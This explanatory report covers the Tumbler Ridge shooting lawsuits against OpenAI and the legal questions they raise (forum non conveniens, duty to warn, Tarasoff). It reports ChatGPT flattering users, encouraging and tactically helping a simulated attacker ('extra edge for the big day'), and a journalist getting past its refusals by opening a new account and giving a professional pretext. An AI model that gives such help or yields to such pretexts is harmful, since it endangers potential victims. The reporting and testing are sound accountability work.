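This is unsurprising, because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After hours of violent role-play, another violent passage is the most natural continuation, and the training to refuse has to outweigh all of that text. OpenAI discussed the problem in connection with suicide, but the same explanation would apply to a teenager who talked to ChatGPT about shootings for hours at a time.

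Chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was working on the problem and that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than earlier models.

If ChatGPT did praise a homemade gun accessory, that would be a bad case of this. Specialists in threat assessment told Follman that chatbots make it far easier than ordinary internet use does for a troubled person to move from violent thoughts towards action. They described cases in which tactical advice and constant encouragement had sped up someone's planning. Others intervened in those cases before anyone got hurt, so we can't tell from them how often this effect leads to an attack.

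**Safeguards can miss risk that is spread over many chats.** Questions about gun parts and requests for violent short stories are ordinary on their own. A safeguard that checks only one message or conversation will not detect that the same person is asking for both and also writing about suicide. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond reliably across several conversations. Van Rootselaar's new account also separated her later chats from the history that had led to the ban.

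OpenAI published these admissions more than five months before the attack. They were mostly about users who might harm themselves, so they do not prove that the company foresaw a case like this one, but they make it hard to argue that the failures were a complete surprise. Whether such flaws make ChatGPT a legally defective product is a separate question.

The August summary also describes different responses to the two kinds of danger, though a user like Van Rootselaar might have needed both. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT to respond with empathy to users at risk of suicide and direct them to a crisis line. For users who might harm others, it described human review instead.

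### Follman's test of ChatGPT

On 14 April 2026, two months after the attack, Follman tested whether ChatGPT would help someone plan a mass shooting, and he described the test in Mother Jones about three weeks later. He used the chatbot's voice mode on a free account and drew his questions from his research into hundreds of attacks. He never told ChatGPT outright that he intended to kill anyone, since many attackers hide their plans, but he made his hints more and more obvious.

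His first attempt failed. ChatGPT gave him a rifle training schedule, but after he mentioned that he would not be shooting at a range, it kept urging him to stay within the law. He then opened another account, which took about a minute, and started again with similar questions.

This time ChatGPT cooperated for most of a conversation of about 20 minutes. It adapted the training schedule to account for people running and screaming and police shooting back. It discussed which rifle to choose after he mentioned the weapons used in two school massacres, and it gave advice on ammunition and on filming the event. When he suggested practising with people screaming around him, it said this would give him an "extra edge for the big day".

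ChatGPT's safeguards took effect again when he asked about shooting from a distance. He got past them by giving a professional reason for the question, and ChatGPT listed several tactical considerations. After that, it mostly refused to answer.

Follman showed the full exchange to a threat-assessment expert with decades of experience, who spoke anonymously. The expert considered the test valid and called the results "very disturbing". He said young attackers are often unsure whether they want to go through with it, and a good response would ask what is wrong, show concern and encourage them to tell an adult. He was troubled by the tactical advice and by finding almost none of this in ChatGPT's replies.

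OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions about the test, including whether its automated system had flagged his account. A spokesperson told him that the company has a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools for violence and had already strengthened its safeguards. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read Follman's interpretation with some care. However, he published long excerpts from the conversation, so readers can judge ChatGPT's answers themselves.

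The test shows that the safeguards could fail badly, but not how often they did. Follman had two conversations on one day, and one of them went roughly as OpenAI would have wanted. To measure a failure rate, researchers would have to repeat the same requests many times, ideally with several chatbots, and count the refusals. Voice mode may also behave differently from the typed version, and Follman did not report which model he used.

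For someone determined to get help, though, an occasional failure may be enough. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If a safeguard stopped a dangerous conversation nine times out of ten, and each attempt were independent, a user who tried ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are not fully independent, and a company can make retrying harder by recognising people who come back, though OpenAI stopped neither Follman nor Van Rootselaar from coming back.

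The test took place eight months after GPT-5 became the default and after OpenAI had announced further improvements in response to Tumbler Ridge. So the problem also affected a later version of ChatGPT than the one Van Rootselaar first used in 2025. But OpenAI changes its models often, and a single test from April is weak evidence about how current models would respond.

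## Who has sued OpenAI, and what do they claim?

One family sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026. Seven suits followed in federal court in San Francisco in April, then 30 more on 2 September. The province itself sued on 21 September. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was dangerous and told nobody, and that ChatGPT was an unsafe product that drew her further into violence. The people harmed want damages and OpenAI's internal records. The province also wants OpenAI to cover public costs such as a new school, and it wants a court to order the company to change how it handles violent conversations.

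### The first claim, in British Columbia

Cia Edmonds sued on 9 March, four weeks after the attack. According to IBTimes UK, she filed a notice of civil claim, British Columbia's version of a complaint, against OpenAI for herself and her two daughters. She filed it in the B.C. Supreme Court, a trial court. One daughter, 12-year-old Maya Gebala, survived the attack with a brain injury. The family says she was trying to lock a library door during the attack, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

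According to Tech Newsday's summary of the claim, Edmonds alleged that 12 employees who monitored ChatGPT had read the conversations, found a serious threat to others and recommended telling the police, and that OpenAI's leaders refused. This goes further than The Wall Street Journal's report, in which only some of the employees wanted to call the police. The family had not yet had a chance to obtain OpenAI's records through the court, so the Journal was probably its main source.

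She also alleged that the chatbot gave "information, guidance and assistance" for such an attack, according to The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge MP backs mother's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bob Zimmer, the local member of Parliament, called the suit "justified" based on the news coverage he had read.

The family's lawyers said they wanted to learn the whole truth about the shooting, obtain compensation and prevent another attack. They soon turned to the California courts. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* reported in April that the legal team had started a case in Canada and then "severed" it to sue in the United States. The article did not name the Canadian case, but it was very likely the Gebala family's, since Gebala is a plaintiff in one of the American suits. Severing a claim usually means separating it from the others, so the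 family may not have dropped the Canadian case. If the California court sends the lawsuits back to Canada, an open case in British Columbia could be useful.

### The seven suits of April

On 29 April, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Global News reported that five of the suits concern people who died and two concern people who survived with injuries. Less precise coverage, such as iPhone in Canada's *Tumbler Ridge Families Sue OpenAI in California Over Shooter Warnings* (2026), described the plaintiffs as the families of all eight people killed.

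The Vancouver firm Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott and Jay Edelson's Chicago firm, Edelson PC, filed the cases. Edelson PC had already sued OpenAI in August 2025 on behalf of the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It alleged that GPT-4o had validated the boy's suicidal thoughts, and it makes a similar argument about violence in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The firm works on contingency, so its clients pay nothing unless they win.

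In a summary of its AI cases, Edelson PC (2026) lists five types of claim in the April complaints:

- Negligence is carelessness that harms someone the defendant had a duty to protect. The families say that OpenAI ignored its own reviewers and then did nothing when the shooter opened a second account.
- Wrongful death lets close relatives recover for what they lost when someone died, such as financial support. They still have to prove that the defendant did something wrong, for example that it was negligent.
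- Aiding and abetting means knowingly giving substantial help to someone who is harming others.
- Product liability makes a company pay for injuries that a defective product causes. Here the families allege a design defect, a flaw in how OpenAI designed ChatGPT that made it unreasonably dangerous.
- Unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices under a California statute. Judges mostly enforce it by ordering a company to change its conduct or return money, not by awarding damages.

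Gebala's lawyers make two arguments about ChatGPT's design. They argue that GPT-4o "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" instead of challenging them or directing users to real-world help (Geoff Brumfiel, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, NPR, carried by Michigan Public, 2026). They also object that OpenAI let ChatGPT discuss violence with users at all, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*. Taken literally, the second argument would make a chatbot defective for helping with a murder mystery. The first is narrower and easier to test against the chat logs, which would show whether ChatGPT ever challenged the shooter.

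A more unusual allegation is that ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence. Gebala's lawyers quote Altman, who said on a podcast in July 2025 that people, especially the young, use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". A therapist has a special relationship with a patient, which in California can create a duty to protect people the patient threatens. The lawyers argue that if ChatGPT acted as a therapist, OpenAI took on a similar duty. Altman's remark supports their description of how people use the product, but he made it a month after the ban, so it is weak evidence of what the company was thinking when it decided not to call the police.

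The families argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack because ChatGPT users had already carried out three others. In January 2025, a man who had consulted ChatGPT blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. In April, a gunman who had used it extensively opened fire at Florida State University. In May, a boy in Finland stabbed three girls at his school after using it for nearly four months to help him prepare, according to the complaints. All three attacks happened before OpenAI reviewed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and the company knew about at least one such case by then. It has acknowledged that it identified an account linked to the Florida suspect soon after that shooting and gave information to the police, Mother Jones reported.

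The families also allege that OpenAI did not warn the RCMP because it feared setting a precedent. In their account, reporting one user would have meant reporting every user whom the safety team caught planning violence, and the public would have learned how many there were. This is not fully convincing, because OpenAI was reportedly already making 15 to 30 referrals a year. But a lower threshold could have meant many more, so it is plausible that OpenAI feared the increase.

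In their complaints, the families compare OpenAI's conduct with Ford's handling of the Pinto in the 1970s. They say Ford kept selling the car after its engineers warned about deadly fuel-tank fires, because settling with bereaved families would cost less than a repair. To make the comparison persuasive, the families will need internal records showing that OpenAI's leaders made a similar calculation. No such records are public so far.

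Edelson told Global News that it was "hard to imagine that we won't ask for at least a billion dollars". *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (Chiang, 2026) also presents the figure as the lawyer's forecast of what the families will seek. All seven families asked for jury trials, which their lawyers expected in 2027.

### Thirty more plaintiffs

On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school during the attack also sued OpenAI and Altman in the same federal court. Their filings brought the total there to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

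The new plaintiffs' lawyer, John Rice, described them as eyewitnesses to murder and to emergency efforts to save lives. Since police counted only two survivors with serious wounds, most of these plaintiffs' injuries are probably psychological. Courts tend to be more cautious about claims for psychological injuries than for gunshot wounds, partly because a single disaster can have many witnesses. The new plaintiffs may therefore have a harder case than the families who sued in April, even if a jury accepts everything they allege about OpenAI.

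Bond reported that their claims are otherwise similar to the earlier ones. The main addition is the disputed allegation that the company's public-relations side, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was protecting its reputation. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), they allege that either "the risk of real-world deaths never factored into the calculation" or the company considered those deaths acceptable.

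That allegation also matters to the plaintiffs' claim for punitive damages. Chiang reported that they want "historic" damages, both compensatory, to make up for their losses, and punitive, to punish especially bad conduct. Under California law, a company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if someone senior, such as an officer or director, took part in, authorised or ratified it. The complaint by Deidre Rushlow, the seventh-grade teacher, alleges that Altman "ratified" the decision. Punitive damages would be much harder to win if only middle managers had rejected the investigators' advice.

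They are also asking for all of OpenAI's internal documents about its decision not to inform the police, and for measures to prevent future attacks.

### The failed mediation

Premier Eby called OpenAI's exit from mediation "disgraceful" and blamed it for the September suits. The Canadian Press reported that he wanted the province to join the litigation, as long as this did not interfere with the families' own cases. On the day the new plaintiffs sued, the Government of British Columbia (2026) accused OpenAI of making "no meaningful efforts to address the harm".

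In its public replies, OpenAI gives no comparable account of why the talks failed. Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that the company had approached the litigation with respect for the victims and the legal process, and would continue to engage in good faith. He did not mention the mediation in the remarks she quoted.

Eby's government was preparing its own suit, so he was not a neutral observer. Parties to a mediation are normally free to leave it, and they usually keep their offers confidential, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI refused a reasonable settlement or the plaintiffs asked for more than the company thought a court would award. Later that month, news outlets reported that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the existing suits. It may have wanted a ruling on whether the claims were legally valid before paying to settle them.

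### British Columbia's suit

The Government of British Columbia (2026) announced in July that it was hiring lawyers in Vancouver and California to pursue OpenAI. On 21 September it sued the company and Altman in the federal court in San Francisco. Attorney General Niki Sharma said the case would focus on OpenAI's "failure to notify law enforcement" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

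The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their review team's advice to contact the RCMP. It cites the whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. The province's account therefore does not independently confirm the Journal's. Dozens of complaints now describe the same discussions inside OpenAI, but much of their content may come from the same few people.

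The province also argues that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" although its protections were "inadequate and unenforced", and that the chatbot had a record of validating users in crisis. It alleges that Altman promised reforms in his letter of apology and never followed through, even though Sharma tried to engage with the company. OpenAI has announced several changes since the shooting, so the strength of that allegation depends on exactly what he promised.

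British Columbia is asking for two things that set its case apart. The first is repayment of the public money it says it has had to spend on a replacement school, mental health care and other effects of the attack. Workers began to tear down the old school over the summer. Families can claim for their own losses but not for a public building, so without the province's suit, taxpayers would bear that cost even if the families won. OpenAI could answer that the shooting left the building standing and that the government chose to demolish it. The province would then have to persuade the court that nobody could reasonably expect children to go back there. Officials have said that any proceeds will go towards supporting the community, including the new school.

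Second, the province wants a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The plaintiffs from the school also want preventive measures, so the two sides' requests differ less on this point than they appear to. Such an order could affect ChatGPT users far beyond British Columbia. It would also be hard to write, because a judge would have to decide which conversations OpenAI must act on and how much evidence of danger it needs first.

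Sharma said OpenAI had refused the government's request for the shooter's chat history and that everyone should ask why. In a statement to Weichel, the company called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it remained committed to working with governments and the police. It did not answer the specific allegations.

### From silence to active help

Public attention has moved from OpenAI's silence to ChatGPT's replies. In March, The Associated Press (2026) opened its report on the Edmonds claim with the allegation that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack. By September, Claims Journal was quoting Edelson's description of "technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders".

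Edmonds had already accused ChatGPT of helping, so the lawsuits changed less than this suggests. In April, the lawyers added detail to the accusation with a theory about how GPT-4o's design made it dangerous, and Edelson predicted that the chats would show it "actively pushing the shooter into this mindset". Mother Jones published its first quotations from the chats on 24 September, three days after the province sued, so none of the complaints described here could have relied on that article. The plaintiffs may now want to amend them.

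The argument about ChatGPT's help is useful to the plaintiffs because it does not depend on a duty to call the police. A manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous product even if it has no obligation to report the people who use it. To prove aiding and abetting, though, the families must show that OpenAI both knew about the danger and helped. That is difficult because OpenAI's employees read the messages on the first account, while the advice about shotguns and evading safeguards reportedly came through the second, which the company says it found only after the attack. The families will probably argue that what OpenAI learned in June 2025 still counted when the same user came back.

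### Why California?

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and Sharma said the case was brought there because the company decided in the United States not to report the account. If the case is mainly about that decision, many of the important witnesses and records are probably in California.

Rice was more open about the money, telling Global News that a Canadian court cannot condemn or deter misconduct by "a company of this size". Canadian law supports his point. The Supreme Court of Canada has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, and inflation has raised the cap to somewhat under C$500,000. Canadian courts also tend to award much smaller punitive damages than American juries do. The cap does not cover the cost of care or lost earnings, which can run into millions for a child with a permanent brain injury, so Gebala's family could still recover a large sum in Canada.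 Bereaved parents and witnesses stand to lose more if their cases move there.

A billion dollars in damages would be a serious penalty for most companies, but OpenAI's planned share sale could value it at up to a trillion dollars, according to a Reuters report cited by Global News. Rice's argument about deterrence is therefore strongest if the damages come with bad publicity or a court order.

A California judge could keep the cases and still apply British Columbia's law, rather than American law, to some questions, including damages. OpenAI argues that the cases should be heard in British Columbia instead, but that argument is somewhat harder to make because the province itself chose to sue in San Francisco.

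### The October headlines and the number of suits

On 19 October, the Irish site TechCentral.ie published *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026), which covered the suits that victims' families and the government of British Columbia had already filed. It described them as one civil lawsuit, which could be mistaken for a new case. The "tactical advice" was the reported answer about shotguns, which had been public since September. Most of the article is about whether AI companies should have to warn people of threats.

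The exact number of suits is unclear. The seven from April, the 30 from early September and the province's add up to 38, but McIntyre counted 41 in November. The March claim is not one of the missing three, because all 41 cases are in California. The local school district is also suing, which may account for one of them. The news does not appear to have covered the filing of the rest separately, and coverage in November and early December was about OpenAI's motions and the chat logs.

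## How has OpenAI answered in court?

OpenAI has asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss every Tumbler Ridge suit. In September it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, and in November it added that the law gives the plaintiffs no claim. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley does not appear to have ruled on either argument as of 5 December. For parents whose children died, where the cases are heard could decide whether a lawsuit is worth bringing.

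### The motions

OpenAI made the argument about location earlier than most news coverage suggests. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), from the legal news service MLex, summarised one of the company's motions to dismiss on 2 September, the day the school's staff and students announced their suits. OpenAI had presumably filed that motion against the families who sued in April. By 18 September, Weichel reported "dozens of motions". Since 37 suits were pending by then, OpenAI had probably filed much the same document in most or all of them.

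The September motions, as reported, concern only where the cases should be tried. They rely on forum non conveniens, a rule that lets a court decline a case if another country's courts are better placed to hear it. A dismissal on this ground leaves open whether the defendant did anything wrong, and the plaintiffs can sue again in the other country.

The motion of 18 November addresses the merits of the cases. According to McIntyre, OpenAI and Altman argue that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech. If Corley agrees, her ruling could end the cases for good.

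Defendants often make both kinds of argument at once, in case one fails. But moving these cases to British Columbia would deprive OpenAI of one of its main defences, because a judge there would not normally apply the First Amendment, and Canada's Charter of Rights does not apply directly to lawsuits between private parties. OpenAI presumably expects to gain more from a Canadian trial than it would lose.

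Corley can first decide where the case should be heard. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in 2007 that a judge may send a case abroad without ruling on the merits. If she does that, the California court will never rule on whether OpenAI should have called the police.

### How forum non conveniens works

The leading case is Piper Aircraft v. Reyno, which the Supreme Court decided in 1981. A small plane had crashed in Scotland, killing six Scottish people. Their representative sued the American manufacturers of the plane and its propeller in the United States and admitted that American law was more favourable. The Court upheld a trial judge's decision to dismiss the case so that it could go ahead in Scotland.

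Under Piper, a judge first asks whether the other country's courts are available and adequate. If they are, the judge weighs private factors, such as where the witnesses and documents are and what a trial would cost, and public factors, such as which community has more interest in the dispute and whose law applies. The defendant must show that the balance favours dismissal. Judges normally give a plaintiff's choice of court a lot of weight, but less when the plaintiff is foreign, because a foreigner is less likely to have chosen an American court for convenience.

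Nearly all the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs live in Canada, so that last rule helps OpenAI. But they sued the company in its home city, where it can hardly argue that defending itself there is a burden.

### Are British Columbia's courts available and adequate?

OpenAI should be able to show easily that British Columbia's courts are available. It can agree to accept the province's jurisdiction, and judges often make such a promise a condition of dismissal. *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that Cia Edmonds's claim has been in the B.C. Supreme Court since March. The province's usual time limit for injury claims is two years, so the other plaintiffs could still sue there.

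Ontario courts have already accepted a separate case against OpenAI, in which news publishers are suing the company for training ChatGPT on their articles. OpenAI argued that its companies are based in the United States and should not have to litigate in Ontario, according to Mondaq's *Canadian media vs OpenAI*. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the United States was clearly the more appropriate place for the case. Ontario's Court of Appeal then dismissed the company's appeal, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

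OpenAI has told an Ontario court that a lawsuit over website scraping should be heard where the company is based, and a California court that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits should be heard in Canada. These positions are compatible, because the right court depends on the dispute, and a mass shooting is tied to one place much more closely than website scraping is. But the Ontario case makes it harder for OpenAI to treat the location of its headquarters as incidental, as it did in the California motion quoted by MLex, which described it as one of the companies that "happen to be headquartered in the state".

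On adequacy, the individual plaintiffs argued in a filing of 5 November that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs, McIntyre reported. The province's Family Compensation Act mainly replaces money that the dead person would have provided, and a 12-year-old does not support anyone financially. The Act pays nothing for grief. California does not pay for grief as such either, but it lets parents claim for the loss of a child's love and companionship.

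This is a serious complaint about British Columbia's law, but under Piper it is a weak argument against moving the cases. The Supreme Court held that less favourable law should ordinarily carry little weight, unless the remedy is so inadequate that it is "no remedy at all". In 2001 the federal appeals court that covers California sent a case brought by plane crash victims to New Zealand, even though that country has largely replaced injury lawsuits with a public compensation scheme. Parents of the dead children could argue that funeral costs are close to no remedy, but survivors who need lifelong care could not make that argument.

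### Witnesses and documents

OpenAI's best argument is that it cannot make witnesses in British Columbia testify in San Francisco. According to MLex, a California court has no power to subpoena the police officers, mental-health workers and school officials there, and much of the evidence about what caused the attack is also in British Columbia. Corley could ask a Canadian court to question a witness on her behalf. Canadian courts usually cooperate with such requests, but the process is slow, and the jury may see only a recording of the testimony.

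The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. OpenAI can answer that it controls its own employees and files and could bring them to Vancouver. The appeals court accepted similar reasoning in the New Zealand case, where the American manufacturers could take their evidence abroad but nobody could force the New Zealand witnesses to come to the United States.

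That reasoning works less well for former employees. If some of the employees who wanted to call the police no longer work at OpenAI, a Canadian court could not compel them to attend. The plaintiffs would have to ask an American court to take their testimony for use in Canada, which federal law allows.

OpenAI also has an interest in sharing the blame. If the RCMP returned a gun that the shooter later used, as a court filing alleges, the company may want to bring the Canadian government into the case. It could try this in British Columbia, but Canada would probably be immune in an American court. The Supreme Court treated the same problem as important in Piper, where the manufacturers wanted to bring in the plane's pilot and operator. A California jury can often assign part of the fault to someone who is not a party to the case, which would reduce OpenAI's disadvantage but not remove it.

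The location of the most important evidence depends on what the trial is about. Witnesses in San Francisco can address what OpenAI knew, who overruled the reviewers and how the company built ChatGPT. Most of the witnesses who can address whether a call to the police would have stopped the attack are in British Columbia. The plaintiffs have to prove both parts, so some important testimony will come from abroad wherever the trial takes place.

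### Local interest and the governing law

OpenAI argues that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that the province's "courts and jurors are best suited to assess" them, Weichel reported. It also says the lawsuits will overlap with Canada's examination of its institutions.

This describes the defence's version of the case better than the plaintiffs'. OpenAI will presumably try to show that local institutions missed chances to prevent the attack, and a San Francisco jury would be poorly placed to judge how a rural RCMP detachment should handle seized guns. But the plaintiffs are suing over a decision a Californian company made about its own product. California has an interest in how its companies behave, even when the people they harm live elsewhere.

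Another public factor is whose law applies, because judges prefer to apply law they know. A federal court hearing these claims would follow California's method, which compares how much each place's policy would suffer if the court ignored its law. In 1974, California's highest court used that method in a case about a Mexican man who had died in a car accident in California. It refused to apply Mexico's limit on damages, reasoning that the limit existed to protect Mexican defendants and that the defendants were Californians. The Tumbler Ridge families can make the same argument about British Columbia's limits, but their position is weaker in one respect because their relatives died in British Columbia, not California.

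If Corley applies some Canadian law, she can hear from experts on it. British Columbia's courts use English and follow the common law, so applying its law would be easier than applying foreign law often is in international cases.

A 2011 ruling by the same appeals court helps the plaintiffs. Indigenous Peruvians had sued Occidental Petroleum over pollution in the Amazon, filing in Los Angeles, where the company was then based. The trial judge sent the case to Peru, but the appeals court reversed the decision, calling forum non conveniens an exceptional tool. It criticised the judge for giving too little weight to the company being sued at home and for imposing no conditions to protect the plaintiffs.

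### What difference does the province's suit make?

OpenAI began arguing that British Columbia's interest outweighed California's before the provincial government filed its own suit in the California court on 21 September. The province has since opposed OpenAI's attempt to keep the chat logs sealed. Both actions make it harder for the company to present itself as the protector of provincial concerns.

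The suit may also weaken the argument about evidence. The province and the school district are now parties, so Corley can order them to hand over relevant records in their control and to make officials available for questioning. A foreign government that sues in an American court also loses its immunity from counterclaims about the same events, so OpenAI may be able to countersue the province. None of this gives the court power over the RCMP, which is a federal force, or over doctors who do not work for the province.

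However, a court can reject a government's choice of where to sue. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, India sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. India's lawyers argued that its own courts could not cope with the case. The judge disagreed and sent it to India in 1986. Three years later Union Carbide settled for $470 million, which many survivors considered far too small.

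Bhopal is a warning for British Columbia, but the cases differ in an important way. An Indian subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant, and most of the people who had operated it were in India. The plaintiffs say OpenAI employees in California reviewed and closed Van Rootselaar's account, and no Canadian subsidiary stood between those employees and the user.

The plaintiffs seem somewhat more likely than not to keep their cases in San Francisco. OpenAI is based there, it probably made the disputed decision there, and the government with the strongest local interest wants the trial there. But trial judges have wide discretion on this question, and having witnesses in Canada is a real difficulty for the plaintiffs.

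### What would change in Canada?

Damages would probably be much lower, for the reasons John Rice and the November filing give. That could also reduce any settlement, because OpenAI has less reason to offer a large sum if the worst likely verdict is small.

The plaintiffs could also lose their juries. The American constitution guarantees a jury in most federal suits for damages. In British Columbia either side can ask for one, but a judge can refuse if the evidence is too technical or complicated for jurors. A judge might well refuse in a case about how OpenAI trained its models and set its classifiers, so OpenAI's reference to British Columbia's "jurors" does not mean the plaintiffs would get a jury there.

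**Access to OpenAI's internal records might matter most.** The company would have to produce relevant documents in either country, but the plaintiffs could question fewer people in Canada. In an American federal case, each side can normally question ten witnesses under oath before trial, for up to seven hours each. In British Columbia, a plaintiff can normally question one representative of a company for up to seven hours. A judge in either place can allow more. One representative may not be enough for plaintiffs who want to know which executive rejected the reviewers' advice.

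Canadian rules also require the parties to keep documents they obtain this way confidential until someone uses them in open court. American judges often order similar secrecy, but only if someone asks and gives a reason.

OpenAI did not comply with a first request for records from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, so the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OpenAI is challenging the order in the B.C. Supreme Court, which would probably also hear the lawsuits if they moved to British Columbia.

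A court handling a lawsuit has different powers from a regulator. A judge can punish a defendant who withholds evidence, in serious cases by throwing out its defence, so the comparison does not show that the plaintiffs would get no evidence in Canada. But in California they have evidently already seen the chat logs, since they proposed specific redactions.

If Corley sends the cases to Canada, she could reduce some of these disadvantages by requiring OpenAI to accept the Canadian court's jurisdiction, give up any defence based on time limits and make its California employees available. She could not require a Canadian judge to award American damages.

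### Where the cases stand

Corley is handling the suits together in practice, though she may not have formally consolidated them. OpenAI's November motion covers all 41, and her order on the chat logs refers to "these cases". The court can assign related lawsuits to one judge while each keeps its own plaintiff, claims and trial. This would suit the Tumbler Ridge cases, which raise largely the same questions about OpenAI's conduct but involve very different injuries.

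The judge's only reported substantive ruling so far is the 3 December order on the logs, which does not decide where the trial should take place or whether the claims are valid. The two sides have until 17 December to meet about sealing the conversations on weapons and explosives.

The press has not reported a hearing date for the motions to dismiss. Under the court's ordinary rules, a judge can hear a motion no sooner than 35 days after filing. The earliest date for the November motion is therefore 23 December, though judges often set a later one. The argument over location is further along because the plaintiffs answered it a month ago.

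If Corley keeps the cases, OpenAI will normally have to wait until they end to appeal her decision on location. If she sends them to Canada, the plaintiffs can appeal immediately, but the appeal could easily take a year or more. The trials their lawyers expected in 2027 would then be unlikely in either country.

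## Did OpenAI have a legal duty to warn?

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to warn under the ordinary rule. In California, as in Canada, people generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else, even if they know about the danger. The plaintiffs therefore need an exception. They can argue that OpenAI had a special relationship with Van Rootselaar, that it took on a duty by reviewing her chats, or that ChatGPT itself made her more dangerous. The last argument fits California law best, but it depends heavily on chat logs that are still sealed.

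British Columbia brings eight claims under California law, centred on a duty to warn that no court has yet applied to an AI company, according to a September 2026 briefing on the case by Parminder Kumar Sharma. Judge Corley could decide early whether OpenAI had this duty, because in California a judge, not a jury, decides whether a duty exists. At this stage she would assume that reviewers saw a credible threat, as the plaintiffs claim.

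### The rule about strangers

An 1872 California statute makes people responsible for injuries they cause through carelessness. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, a 2021 California Supreme Court ruling, Justice Kruger explained that this general duty covers people who create a risk or make someone's position worse. Someone who comes across a drowning swimmer or a mugging generally has no duty to help.

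The court has admitted that this rule can look morally questionable. Judges keep it partly because they think people should be free to decide whether to help a stranger, and partly because a duty to rescue is hard to define. For example, if fifty people watch someone drown, it is unclear which of them the family should be able to sue.

Colin Doyle, who teaches at LMU Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, applied the same thinking to Tumbler Ridge. He told CBC News that American law generally "disfavors" holding a company responsible for other people's independent acts, according to LMU's *Why the families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims may face difficult issues*.

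### The Tarasoff case

The best-known exception comes from a killing in Berkeley in 1969. According to the victim's parents, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, in August that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff.

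Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, and told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes and not to detain Poddar. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share an apartment with him near her home. Nobody had warned Tarasoff or her parents before Poddar killed her on 27 October.

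The parents sued the university, the therapists and the police, and lost in the trial court. The state's highest court ruled on their appeal in December 1974, then reheard the case and issued a new decision in July 1976. Justice Tobriner's majority opinion in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, they may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take some other step.

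The American Psychiatric Association had objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and tend to overpredict it. Tobriner answered that therapists need only exercise the skill of a reasonable professional, and that saving lives justifies some unnecessary warnings. The therapists also argued that patients would stop confiding in them. Tobriner accepted that confidentiality was valuable but wrote that it "ends where the public peril begins".

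This reasoning helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, but another part of the ruling helps OpenAI. The campus police knew about the threat and had briefly held Poddar, but the court found they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with him. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* sets out one argument for extending the case to AI companies, which is that someone with special knowledge of a serious threat, and the means to address it, may have to act. The police had both and still had no duty to warn, because the ruling also requires a special relationship.

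The therapists had called the police, which the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI should have done. The court still let Tarasoff's parents pursue their claim because nobody had warned her or anyone likely to tell her.

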